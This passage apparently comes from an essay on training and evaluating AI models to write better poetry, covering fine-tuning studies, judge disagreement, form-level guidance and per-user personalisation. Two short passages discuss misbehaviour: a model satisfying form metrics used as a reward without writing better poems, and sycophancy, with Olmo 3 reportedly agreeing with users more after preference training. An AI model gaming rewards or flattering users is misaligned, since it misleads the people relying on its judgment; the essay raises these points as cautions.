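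Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the human writers would have charged $25,000 for the same length. Copyright may matter more than price. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on an author's books should not count as fair use under American law if the model is meant to imitate that author. Developers could avoid the problem by using older books that are out of copyright. Cowen might prefer those, since he told Foody that he distrusts most contemporary poets and suggested taking standards from the age when an art was at its best.

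### Fine-tuning on Arabic poems

Fine-tuning has also improved poems, at least for models that initially wrote them badly. In *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects*, researchers collected 427,337 poems and turned them into about 1.35 million exercises. In some, a model had to write a poem with a given metre, rhyme or theme. In others, it had to continue a poem or identify its period. There were also exercises in which Gemini changed a poem's words or broke its metre, and the model had to restore the original.

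Two people with experience of Arabic poetry rated the results of 100 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each poem. Their scores ran from 1 to 5:

| | Overall, before | Overall, after | Poetic quality, before | Poetic quality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B, built for Arabic | 3.02 | 3.99 | 2.87 | 3.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, multilingual | 2.24 | 3.66 | 1.91 | 3.58 |

These are large gains, but they don't show how close the poems came to good human ones, because the raters saw no human poems. Most of the training poems were historical and in standard Arabic, so the models may also have learned to sound traditional. The researchers didn't try preference training on the same poems, which would have allowed a direct comparison with DPO.

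An AI judge and human raters disagreed about whether fine-tuning improved Qwen's poetry. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored Qwen's newly written poems at 1.96 before fine-tuning and about 1.8 afterwards, while the human raters' average rose by 1.42 points. The judge scored a larger set of poems than the people did, but the disagreement is too large to ignore. The researchers suggest that AI judges apply formal rules more strictly than people, who allow more freedom of style. Developers who relied on Gemini would have concluded that fine-tuning had made Qwen's poems slightly worse.

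### Guiding the form of a poem

Another approach is to measure how human poems differ from a model's and then ask the model to close the gap. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* uses five measurements:

- the number of words in the poem
- the variety of grammatical endings at the ends of lines
- the share of lines that end with a connecting form, such as the Korean equivalent of "and" or "because"
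- how much the lines vary in length
- the share of characters that are spaces, since poets depart from standard Korean spacing more often than models do

Variation in line length is the standard deviation divided by the average, counting only letters. The rhymed sea poem has lines of 25, 26, 30 and 28 letters, which gives 0.07. The free-verse poem has lines of 21, 38, 13 and 15 letters, which gives 0.45.

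The researchers turned the measurements into instructions for GPT-5.2, such as varying line lengths and using fewer connecting forms, but didn't train the model. Five judges ranked the poems for naturalness in sets of three, giving two points for first place, one for second and none for third. The instructions raised the average score of the model's poems from 26.2 to 45.0 out of 80, against 48.8 for human poems. One judge ranked the guided poems above the human ones overall.

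Four of the five measurements moved most of the way towards the human average. Spacing moved only 13% of the way, so the model may need training to break a habit that strong. The guided model also had help that an ordinary user might not provide. Every prompt included a human poem as a reference, with instructions to match its length.

Developers could turn these measurements into an automatic reward, but a model could satisfy them without writing better poems. Breaking a paragraph into lines at random would vary the line lengths just as much. The measurements also leave out imagery and metaphor, as the researchers acknowledge. They are more useful for correcting known habits than for defining a good poem.

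### Training on one reader's taste

If readers want different poems, a developer could train a model to suit each of them. Foody expects models to learn the tastes of many periods and then work out which of them a particular user shares. This would require far less data than learning a person's taste from scratch, because the model would only have to choose among tastes it had already learned. Gwern's 7,429 ratings, for example, weren't enough to improve GPT-2's music.

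Suppose 60% of readers prefer rhyme and choose the rhymed poem in 80% of pairs, while the other 40% prefer free verse and choose it just as often. A new user sees five pairs and picks free verse in four of them. A reader who prefers free verse is 64 times as likely to make those choices as one who prefers rhyme. After allowing for the larger number of readers who prefer rhyme, the chance that this user prefers free verse is about 98%. Real tastes don't divide so neatly, but a few choices from each user could still keep a minority's favourite poems from disappearing.

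The main risk of training a model on one user's choices is flattery. Users who ask for an opinion on their own poem may well choose the kinder of two answers. When many raters judge the same answers, most have no stake in the poem, so their votes can favour honest criticism. A model trained only on the author's choices would lack that correction. The danger seems real, because the smaller Olmo 3 model agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO, even without training on any individual's preferences. Developers could limit it by using personal choices to decide what kind of poem the model writes, but not how it assesses the user's own work.

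Training a model on one reader's choices could also keep that reader's taste from developing. Hume describes a reader who loves Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty. A model trained on this reader's choices at twenty would keep imitating Ovid, and might never offer the Horace that would have changed their mind.

### Why checkable tasks come first

An automatic test of a model's code costs very little to run, gives the same result whoever runs it, and can check as many attempts as the model can make. Improving the model's poems requires people who know poetry to read each one.

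Ye and Benton's experiment gives a rough idea of the cost. If a human expert at $150 an hour took ten minutes to read a story and comment on it, each grading would cost $25. The 3,000 gradings for the rubric method would cost $75,000, the 7,500 for the smaller fine-tuning run would cost about $190,000, and the 150,000 for direct training would cost $3.75 million. A large laboratory could afford any of these, so expense alone doesn't explain why writing gets less attention.

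Foody said on Conversations with Tyler that Mercor concentrates on work with high economic value. Its index of AI productivity covers fields such as law, medicine, finance and consulting, where experts write tasks and rubrics based on how professionals spend their time. He also said that researchers improve models quickly once they have a good test. Poetry has no widely accepted test and a much smaller market than those fields, so laboratories have little commercial reason to start with it.

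More money would not settle whose taste the test should represent. A laboratory has to choose between poets and popular writers, between living readers and the standards of an earlier age, and between one model for everyone and a different one for each user. It has to take a position on what makes a poem good before it can reward one, whereas it can reward a correct proof even though mathematicians may disagree about which proofs are elegant.
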